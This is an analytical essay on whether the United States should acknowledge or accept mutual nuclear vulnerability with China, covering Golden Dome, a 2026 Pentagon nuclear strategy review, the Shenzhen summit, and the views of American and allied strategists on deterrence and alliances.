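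Trump weakened the 2019 version on the day it appeared. His officials had written that the United States relied on deterrence against Russia and China, but at the Pentagon he announced that the goal was to destroy any missile launched against the United States, "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". The Biden administration restored the full assurance in 2022, writing that the system was "neither intended for, nor capable of" defeating large Russian and Chinese missile attacks, but a Chinese reader could reasonably have wondered whether the assurance would last under later presidents.

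### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, a week into his second term, Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a much larger missile defense system, which the administration later named Golden Dome. The order does not mention China, but it requires plans to defend the country against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", and in American usage China is a peer or near-peer.

In the order, Trump replaced the earlier policy, which he described as staying ahead only of rogue states and of accidental or unauthorised launches. He directed the Pentagon to plan for interceptors in space and ways to defeat missiles before launch, and to list places to protect, in stages, against a "countervalue attack" by nuclear adversaries. Such an attack targets cities and industry, and is how a country with a small surviving force would be expected to retaliate. Another clause commits the United States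 to guaranteeing its own "secure second-strike capability". Read together, these passages aim to preserve the US ability to retaliate while reducing that of other countries.

This changed US policy well before it could change the country's actual vulnerability. Engaging the 80 surviving warheads in the earlier illustration would take 320 interceptors, and the United States has 44. In May 2025 Trump promised to finish the system in about three years for $175 billion. Even if he is badly wrong about the date, Chinese planners have to think about the 2030s, and the administration has told them what it would like to achieve by then.

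The assurance has not reappeared. In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, the administration called for next-generation missile defences, including Golden Dome, with no caveat about China. It used the term "strategic stability" for relations with Russia, while its stated aim for China was to deter a war over Taiwan, ideally by preserving "military overmatch".

The Pentagon's January 2026 National Defense Strategy is friendlier in tone. In it, the Pentagon promised to open more channels to the Chinese military, with a focus on "strategic stability with Beijing", and wrote that it did not aim to dominate China. It also gave Golden Dome the task of defeating "large missile barrages" at an affordable cost, and declared that the United States must never be "vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". That last phrase does not strictly contradict mutual vulnerability, because a country can be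 open to retaliation without being open to blackmail, but it would still make officials hesitate to call the country vulnerable.

The US government therefore still uses the phrase "strategic stability", but without the assurance that once gave it some content. It can evidently use the phrase while planning defenses against Chinese missiles, which is good evidence that the words alone never committed Washington to much.

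### The 2026 nuclear strategy review

The second Trump administration has not written a Nuclear Posture Review. In March 2026 the Pentagon announced a less formal "nuclear strategy review" under Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces. Colby and Correll previewed the results on 5 August at a conference near Omaha.

Colby wanted limited nuclear options that a president could rationally use. He had laid out the reasoning at the National War College in May. In a war close to China and far from America, the opponent may care more about the outcome than Americans do (Colby 2026, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*). A threat to start an all-out nuclear war over such stakes is hard to believe. In Omaha he added that he feared an escalating regional war more than a surprise attack on the United States (Gulf News 2026, *Pentagon official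 warns of regional nuclear war*).

He then came closer to acknowledging mutual vulnerability than any posture review had. "We and China both have nuclear weapons," he said, "so nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate." Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) says he "came close" to recognizing mutual vulnerability, which Washington has traditionally refused to do.

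Perhaps more tellingly, Colby also said that the United States needed a plan that did not depend on blowing up the world, or on "We take them out, you know, problem solved". The second phrase describes a disarming strike, and by dismissing it as a plan he all but conceded that China could retaliate. His case for limited options also suggests this, because a country that could disarm China would need them much less.

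The reported strategy changes fit this reading. NBC News, citing five people familiar with the plans, reported that Colby's draft lowers the priority of damage limitation and puts more emphasis on shorter-range tactical weapons. An extract in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026) describes the new strategy as classified and at odds with decades of settled policy. But the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) notes that Colby wants to de-emphasise the damage limitation requirement, "not necessarily eliminate" it.

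This still falls short of acceptance for several reasons. Colby denied that either side could "absolutely" dominate, which leaves room for a partial advantage, and he did not say that the United States would stop seeking one. A second Arms Control Association piece, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), introduces his sentence by writing that the United States "will have to accept" the situation, but the word "accept" is the association's, not Colby's. Colby was also speaking at a conference, and both he and Correll confirmed that declaratory policy, the public statement of when the United States might use nuclear weapons, would not change. Meanwhile, Golden Dome continues under a presidential order. If the reports are right, the Pentagon is losing interest in the offensive half of damage limitation while the White House funds the defensive half.

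Arms control advocates and congressional hawks attacked different parts of the plan. The Arms Control Association favors dropping the damage limitation requirement because the requirement inflates arsenals and gives an adversary a reason to launch early in a crisis. It strongly opposes adding tactical weapons, which it expects would make nuclear war more likely. The association goes too far in claiming that without damage limitation there would be "no plausible rationale" for a larger American arsenal. Advocates of a build-up also argue that the United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time, which does not depend on disarming either country.

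Critics in Congress objected to giving up nuclear superiority. A senior staff member told NBC that it was "hard to imagine a study that is more out of line" with Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent great again. Supporters of superiority argue that threats to use tactical nuclear weapons are credible only if the United States would also come out ahead in a larger exchange, since otherwise China could answer in kind. Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on its land-based missiles, and it is likely to welcome the tactical weapons too. The United States could end up with both the tactical weapons and a strategic buildup, which would leave little of the restraint that makes Colby's approach resemble acceptance of mutual vulnerability.

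The US government does not appear to have published any version of the review by early December 2026, and it may never publish a full one because the review is classified. Beijing's information about it comes from a few sentences at a conference and some leaks.

### Shenzhen

Diplomacy in the autumn produced no text acknowledging mutual vulnerability. Xi paid a state visit to the White House in September, and on 19 November he, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. In a joint statement, which Xinhua, China's state news agency, published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they committed to "maintaining strategic stability", repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement contains nothing on vulnerability, second strikes or missile defence. Trump and Xi met separately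 the same day, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) mentions oil, farm exports, Taiwan and trade as their subjects.

Xi has now agreed to official talks without the prior American statement that Chinese strategists had asked for. He may not have conceded much, since the leaders set no deadline or format (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*) and Russia's presence gives all three countries more ways to stall. Perkovich had expected three-way official talks to be infeasible until Washington and Beijing had made significant progress bilaterally, which they have not. Trump said after the meeting that an agreement to limit nuclear weapons would be hard to reach but that he would keep working on it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear*).

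## What open acceptance would do to deterrence and alliances

If the talks promised in Shenzhen ever start, they could provide the setting in which Brad Roberts wants Washington to accept mutual vulnerability. Roberts, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy from 2009 to 2013, argues in Santoro's edited volume that acceptance would help the United States and its allies compete with China. Costlow expects even a declaration to divide the United States from its allies.

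### Roberts's case

Roberts judges that the United States cannot escape vulnerability and can only choose whether to plan on that basis. It has put off that choice, and he thinks the delay is harmful because Chinese planners assume the worst, allies grow anxious, and American officials start initiatives that serve no common strategy.

Acceptance would tell Washington what it is competing for. China competes by building up fast, and an American attempt to match that would amount to a bid to recover the nuclear supremacy it once had. Roberts would have it compete for three other things:

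- the ability to threaten what China's leaders value most, even if China adds more weapons and builds missile defences;
- a nuclear guarantee that allies and China both find credible as China's regional nuclear forces improve;
- readiness in case China builds beyond parity with the United States in the next decade, which might also discourage it from trying.

For this he wants a "second to none" arsenal, the standard Washington applied to Moscow after 1972. He would limit conventional strike weapons and homeland defences but still let the United States try to stay ahead of North Korea's missiles. The United States would also keep regional nuclear options for each threshold China might consider crossing, an idea close to Colby's limited options.

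Roberts's plan sets no limit on U.S. nuclear missiles beyond giving up supremacy, even though they are the best weapons for destroying other nuclear missiles. An arsenal "second to none" could still threaten many of China's launchers. Washington would therefore give up less under his version of acceptance than under the one Chinese strategists have in mind, and his version would reassure them less.

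He would rather see an understanding emerge from sustained, high-level talks with Beijing, with allies and Congress consulted along the way, than have the president simply announce that the United States accepts mutual vulnerability. Such an announcement would look "as perishable as any given presidency", and the fate of the missile defence assurance suggests that he was right to worry about this.

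### Whether Roberts changed his mind

In August 2013 Roberts said emphatically that the United States would not recognise its vulnerability to China, because this was not "something Japan wants to hear". Kulacki (2013) reported the remark in a blog post, *Mutual Vulnerability with China a Reality, Not a Choice*. At the time he worked on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

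Roberts had already left office when he wrote *Extended Deterrence and Strategic Stability in Northeast Asia* at the Japanese defence ministry's think tank, so he was not defending policy as an official. The Stimson Center listed him as a former official in a 2013 event notice of the same title, and reported that he had just spent six weeks at the think tank. The paper described two worries that China's military modernisation raised for the alliance with Japan. One was "de-coupling", the risk that the United States might not defend an ally because American cities were exposed. The other was that China would press its maritime claims harder once it was confident that its nuclear weapons could survive an American first strike.

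By 2022 he gave these worries less weight. He still called them well founded, but also saw in them "a longing for days gone by", since nobody could reverse China's progress towards assured retaliation. He reported that some Japanese experts had begun to recognise this. He also thought Washington's old position of tacit acceptance without a binding commitment had made sense while China's force was small and war seemed remote.

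So Roberts's assessment changed because China did, and his change of job explains little. It is harder to tell how far his own preference moved. The 2013 remark described what Washington would do, and Costlow cites a paper Roberts wrote in 2001 as an early discussion of declaring mutual vulnerability.

Roberts has since worked on the problem of facing two large nuclear rivals at once. In a talk summarised in NSI's *China's Emergence as a Second Nuclear Peer* (2023), he said that Congress should strongly support the military's nuclear command in rebuilding and modernising the arsenal. He also co-wrote a workshop summary with Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues in *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (2026). Participants in the December 2025 workshop discussed whether the United States was losing strategic advantage and how it might regain it. This fits the competitive half of his 2022 argument,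 although "advantage" is a more ambitious goal than "second to none".

### What Costlow expects it to cost

Costlow expects American voters to react "very poorly" to a statement that their country is vulnerable to China. The president's opponents would use the statement in campaign advertisements, and members of Congress would vote for more spending on the weapons it seemed to endanger. Chinese leaders would see the president promising restraint while Congress spent more on those weapons, and would wonder whether the next president would withdraw the promise.

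Roberts agrees with much of this. He expects critics to call any change of policy a capitulation, so he argues that Washington must visibly get something substantial in return. He also likes the idea of a standing bipartisan commission to advise Congress after each Nuclear Posture Review. An understanding reached in talks might outlast one declared in a speech, but it could also be abandoned, as even the binding Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was.

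Costlow also thinks only China could exploit the text, and calls it a "Trojan horse". China has the smaller arsenal, so its diplomats could denounce new American weapons as a threat to mutual vulnerability, but Washington could not make the same complaint about Chinese weapons. China also has no peace movement that might press its government for restraint.

Roberts does not address this point, but Costlow's own arguments weaken it. He thinks a threshold of one city would suit Washington, and with that threshold the United States could object to every additional Chinese weapon. He also notes that China is building its own missile defences. American diplomats could object to those too, and would have more to object to as China's arsenal grows. The remaining imbalance is political, because an American president would have to defend each new programme against domestic critics who could quote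 the statement.

The most serious harm Costlow sees in open acceptance is alarm among allies. Most of the forces that would come to their aid are based in the United States, which the president would have just declared vulnerable. Costlow suspects that Beijing wants the statement mainly because it would divide the alliances. He argues that allies may already know the United States is vulnerable, but they would ask why Washington had chosen to announce it. Roberts proposes to address their alarm by holding talks with Japan in parallel with those with China while strengthening the regional nuclear guarantee.

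### A crisis over Taiwan

Analysts explain allies' worry through the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If two countries can destroy each other, neither is likely to start a nuclear war, so each may feel safer starting a smaller war.

If China blockaded Taiwan and the American navy prepared to break the blockade, Japan and others would judge American promises by what happened next, even though Taiwan is not a treaty ally. White (2018), a former Australian defence official, describes the president's choice in *To Reassure U.S. Allies in Asia, Admit Mutual Vulnerability With China*. The president would have to ask whether American interests in Taiwan justified a significant risk that half a million Americans would die. Ten times as many Chinese deaths would not reduce the American loss, and China probably cares more about the outcome.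 If Chinese leaders expect the president to hold back, a blockade looks less dangerous to them.

Acknowledging mutual vulnerability would not in itself change the number of American deaths a president expects from risking nuclear war. If the president sees a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear exchange that kills half a million Americans, the expected loss is 50,000 lives, whatever Washington has said about vulnerability. An acknowledgement could matter only by changing what Beijing believes about American resolve.

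Acceptance could change the loss itself. If the United States had given up weapons and interceptors that would have halved the toll, the expected loss would be 50,000 instead of 25,000, and its threat to intervene would be less believable. This is the best reason for allies to fear acceptance more than acknowledgement, but its strength depends on whether the United States could ever have halved the toll, which Roberts doubts.

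Roberts reported in 2013 that Chinese experts had their own version of the paradox. They believed that American missile defences and conventional strike weapons had made Washington more confident about striking first and its allies bolder in their maritime disputes with China.

### What three allies would want

The volume edited by Santoro has chapters by a Japanese, a South Korean and an Australian scholar, none of whom speaks for a government.

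Masashi Murano, the Japanese contributor, is the most worried. During the Cold War, the United States had the stronger navy and air force in Asia and needed nuclear weapons there mainly to stop Moscow from using its own. China now leads in regional missiles, and Japan's position increasingly resembles that of NATO's European members when they faced a larger Soviet army. China's coast guard is more than twice the size of Japan's, and its ships chase Japanese fishing boats in and around Japanese waters. Murano fears that Beijing would push harder if it thought it could control escalation at the nuclear level. He adds that limiting American homeland defences to accommodate China would also leave the United States more exposed to North Korea, which would weaken its promises to Tokyo and Seoul.

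The war in Ukraine increased this fear. Murano writes that Tokyo would have felt reassured if President Biden had refused to send troops only because Ukraine was not an ally. But Biden kept citing the danger of a third world war, which would also exist in any war with China.

Murano's first condition is that Washington consult its allies before raising mutual vulnerability with Beijing. He also wants stronger conventional forces, including new long-range missiles, and low-yield nuclear weapons at sea until those forces are ready. Japan would help plan the timing and targets of American strikes. He opposes storing American nuclear bombs in Japan, as is done in some NATO countries, because they would invite a first strike. Yet he concedes that China will probably become more assertive "regardless of what Washington says", which suggests that an American acknowledgment of vulnerability is not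 his main concern.

South Koreans worried far more about North Korea than about Chinese nuclear forces, according to Seong-ho Sheen of Seoul National University. They also had economic reasons to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence battery, China retaliated against Lotte, the retailer that had provided the site, and 87 of Lotte's 112 hypermarkets in China closed.

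Sheen thinks Seoul could welcome an acknowledgement only if it steadied the nuclear competition, ideally by leading to arms control, and if Washington also strengthened its nuclear guarantee. He sees a risk in refusal too, since neighboring China might respond by building more weapons. But he fears that an acknowledgement would lead the United States to defer to China. In 2010, after North Korea sank a South Korean patrol ship, Washington announced a joint naval exercise with an aircraft carrier in the Yellow Sea, then moved it to the other side of the peninsula when Beijing objected.

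South Korean doubts about the US nuclear guarantee do not depend on any statement about China. In a 2021 poll that Sheen cites, nearly 87 per cent of respondents expected the United States to intervene in a war on the peninsula, but only 51 per cent expected it to answer a North Korean nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Nearly 70 per cent wanted South Korea to build its own nuclear weapons.

Rod Lyon, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, had to reason from first principles because hardly anyone in Australia was discussing mutual vulnerability between the United States and China. Australian governments have traditionally tolerated nuclear weapons in the hands of great powers that show restraint. Lyon thinks China would easily have met that standard a decade earlier, but that its build-up and coercion of neighbours had since put this in doubt. He also notes that American nuclear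 weapons protect many countries while China's protect only China, so the drawbacks would not be equal for the two sides.

Lyon believes Australia could support an acknowledgement if other American allies broadly agreed, Washington improved its extended deterrence, and China accepted some obligations, such as detailed verification of one part of its nuclear force. He also hoped that a five-power declaration against nuclear war would make China look more responsible. Judging by the 2022 declaration, though, verification seems the better test.

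All three would want the United States to do more for its allies at the same time. Roberts proposes much the same, and his plan would probably win them over more easily than a declaration alone. But the forces that reassured Tokyo could persuade Beijing that Washington had not really accepted mutual vulnerability. If American missiles in Japan could reach Chinese launchers, for example, they would count among the conventional weapons that Roberts wants to limit.

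### Europe after 1972

Sugio Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, sees a warning in what followed the 1972 treaty. As Roberts summarises the argument, the United States accepted mutual vulnerability, and the Soviet Union then spent a decade building up its long-range and regional nuclear forces, intervened in Afghanistan and elsewhere, and put nuclear pressure on NATO. European allies sought new nuclear protection in their own region, and the resulting dispute over regional missiles shook the alliance. The dispute ended in a treaty banning such missiles, largely because Mikhail Gorbachev happened to come to power. Takahashi asks whether Washington and Tokyo are ready for a similar crisis, and whether they are counting on similar luck in Beijing.

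The analogy shows that a superpower can accept mutual vulnerability and still face a more aggressive rival, but not that acceptance caused the aggression. The Soviet Union could already retaliate before the 1972 treaty and would have had the same weapons without it. Roberts similarly argues that China has growing ambitions and better forces whether or not Washington accepts vulnerability, though he concedes that acceptance might make matters worse if the United States did nothing else. Takahashi's history supports preparing the regional defences before openly accepting vulnerability, because NATO had to improvise its response after the Soviet missiles had appeared.

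### Whether candour would help

White argues that acknowledging vulnerability would reassure allies, contrary to the objection that it would unsettle them. Allies know that China can hit American cities, he argues, so they will believe a promise to defend them only if Washington shows that it understands and accepts the risk. Refusing to mention the risk makes Washington look unwilling to run it. He thinks American frankness about this danger helped hold the Cold War alliances together. Kulacki had made a shorter version of the argument in 2013, doubting that "a policy of denial" would comfort nervous Japanese planners.

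The logic is sound, but the history supports it less than White suggests. Heather Williams found no explicit American acceptance of mutual vulnerability in the Cold War, and NATO's European members complained about much vaguer texts. They could also rely on a large stock of American nuclear weapons in Europe. Roberts notes that the United States removed 97 per cent of these in the 1990s, along with all those in Asia. An admission would reassure allies only if the president added that the United States would fight anyway, because otherwise it would sound like an excuse not to.

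Perkovich's case for a declaration depends less on presidential rhetoric. He thinks leaders who ignore a real danger take reckless risks and waste money, and that neither side can limit an arms race while one of them hopes to escape vulnerability. In his view, a declaration would also push Washington and its partners to spend on what they most need in a regional war, such as secure communications, anti-submarine forces and aircraft that can survive attacks on their bases. It would show other countries that the United States was willing to negotiate, and leave China to explain any refusal.

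Perkovich dismisses the fear that a declaration would embolden Beijing. He argues that Chinese leaders believe Washington wants military superiority and the end of Communist rule, and that only very credulous people would abandon that belief because of "a nice declaration". This is a good reply to Costlow, but leaders that suspicious would not be reassured by a declaration either. The remaining benefits are to American planning and to opinion in third countries. Perkovich would make the declaration without waiting for a Chinese concession, because he thinks Beijing has the stronger position when it refuses to make concessions in return for a statement of fact. Roberts and Dunn would hold out for something in return, which seems wiser if the United States also commits to limits on its forces.

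### Protecting allies by protecting the homeland

White would make American promises believable by admitting the risk to American cities, but advocates of missile defence want to reduce that risk instead. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) argues that the United States should abandon mutual vulnerability. He says an enemy could now frighten Washington out of a regional war with a handful of missiles, but would have to launch dozens or hundreds against a strong defence. Peters expects the enemy not to fire at all, because an attack of that size would be far more likely to provoke a response it found unacceptable. He also thinks American leaders would be more willing to use nuclear weapons for an ally in extreme circumstances if their own country had some protection.

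His other argument is that mutual vulnerability cannot work among three large nuclear powers, because any two could combine to disarm the third. China and Russia together could have many more warheads than the United States, as Murano also warned. But this danger is a reason to make American weapons hard to destroy. Guarding against it does not require the United States to be able to stop Chinese retaliation.

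The point about small attacks is stronger, and a president could act on it without denying that the country is vulnerable, because a shield that stops five missiles but not 200 would not change that. But a shield able to defeat dozens of missiles might also defeat whatever China had left after an American first strike. Peters replies that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the early Cold War, despite having a great advantage. That may be fair evidence of American intentions, but the danger in a crisis comes from what Chinese leaders fear. Roberts warns that if that fear led them to fire early, their targets would include American allies.
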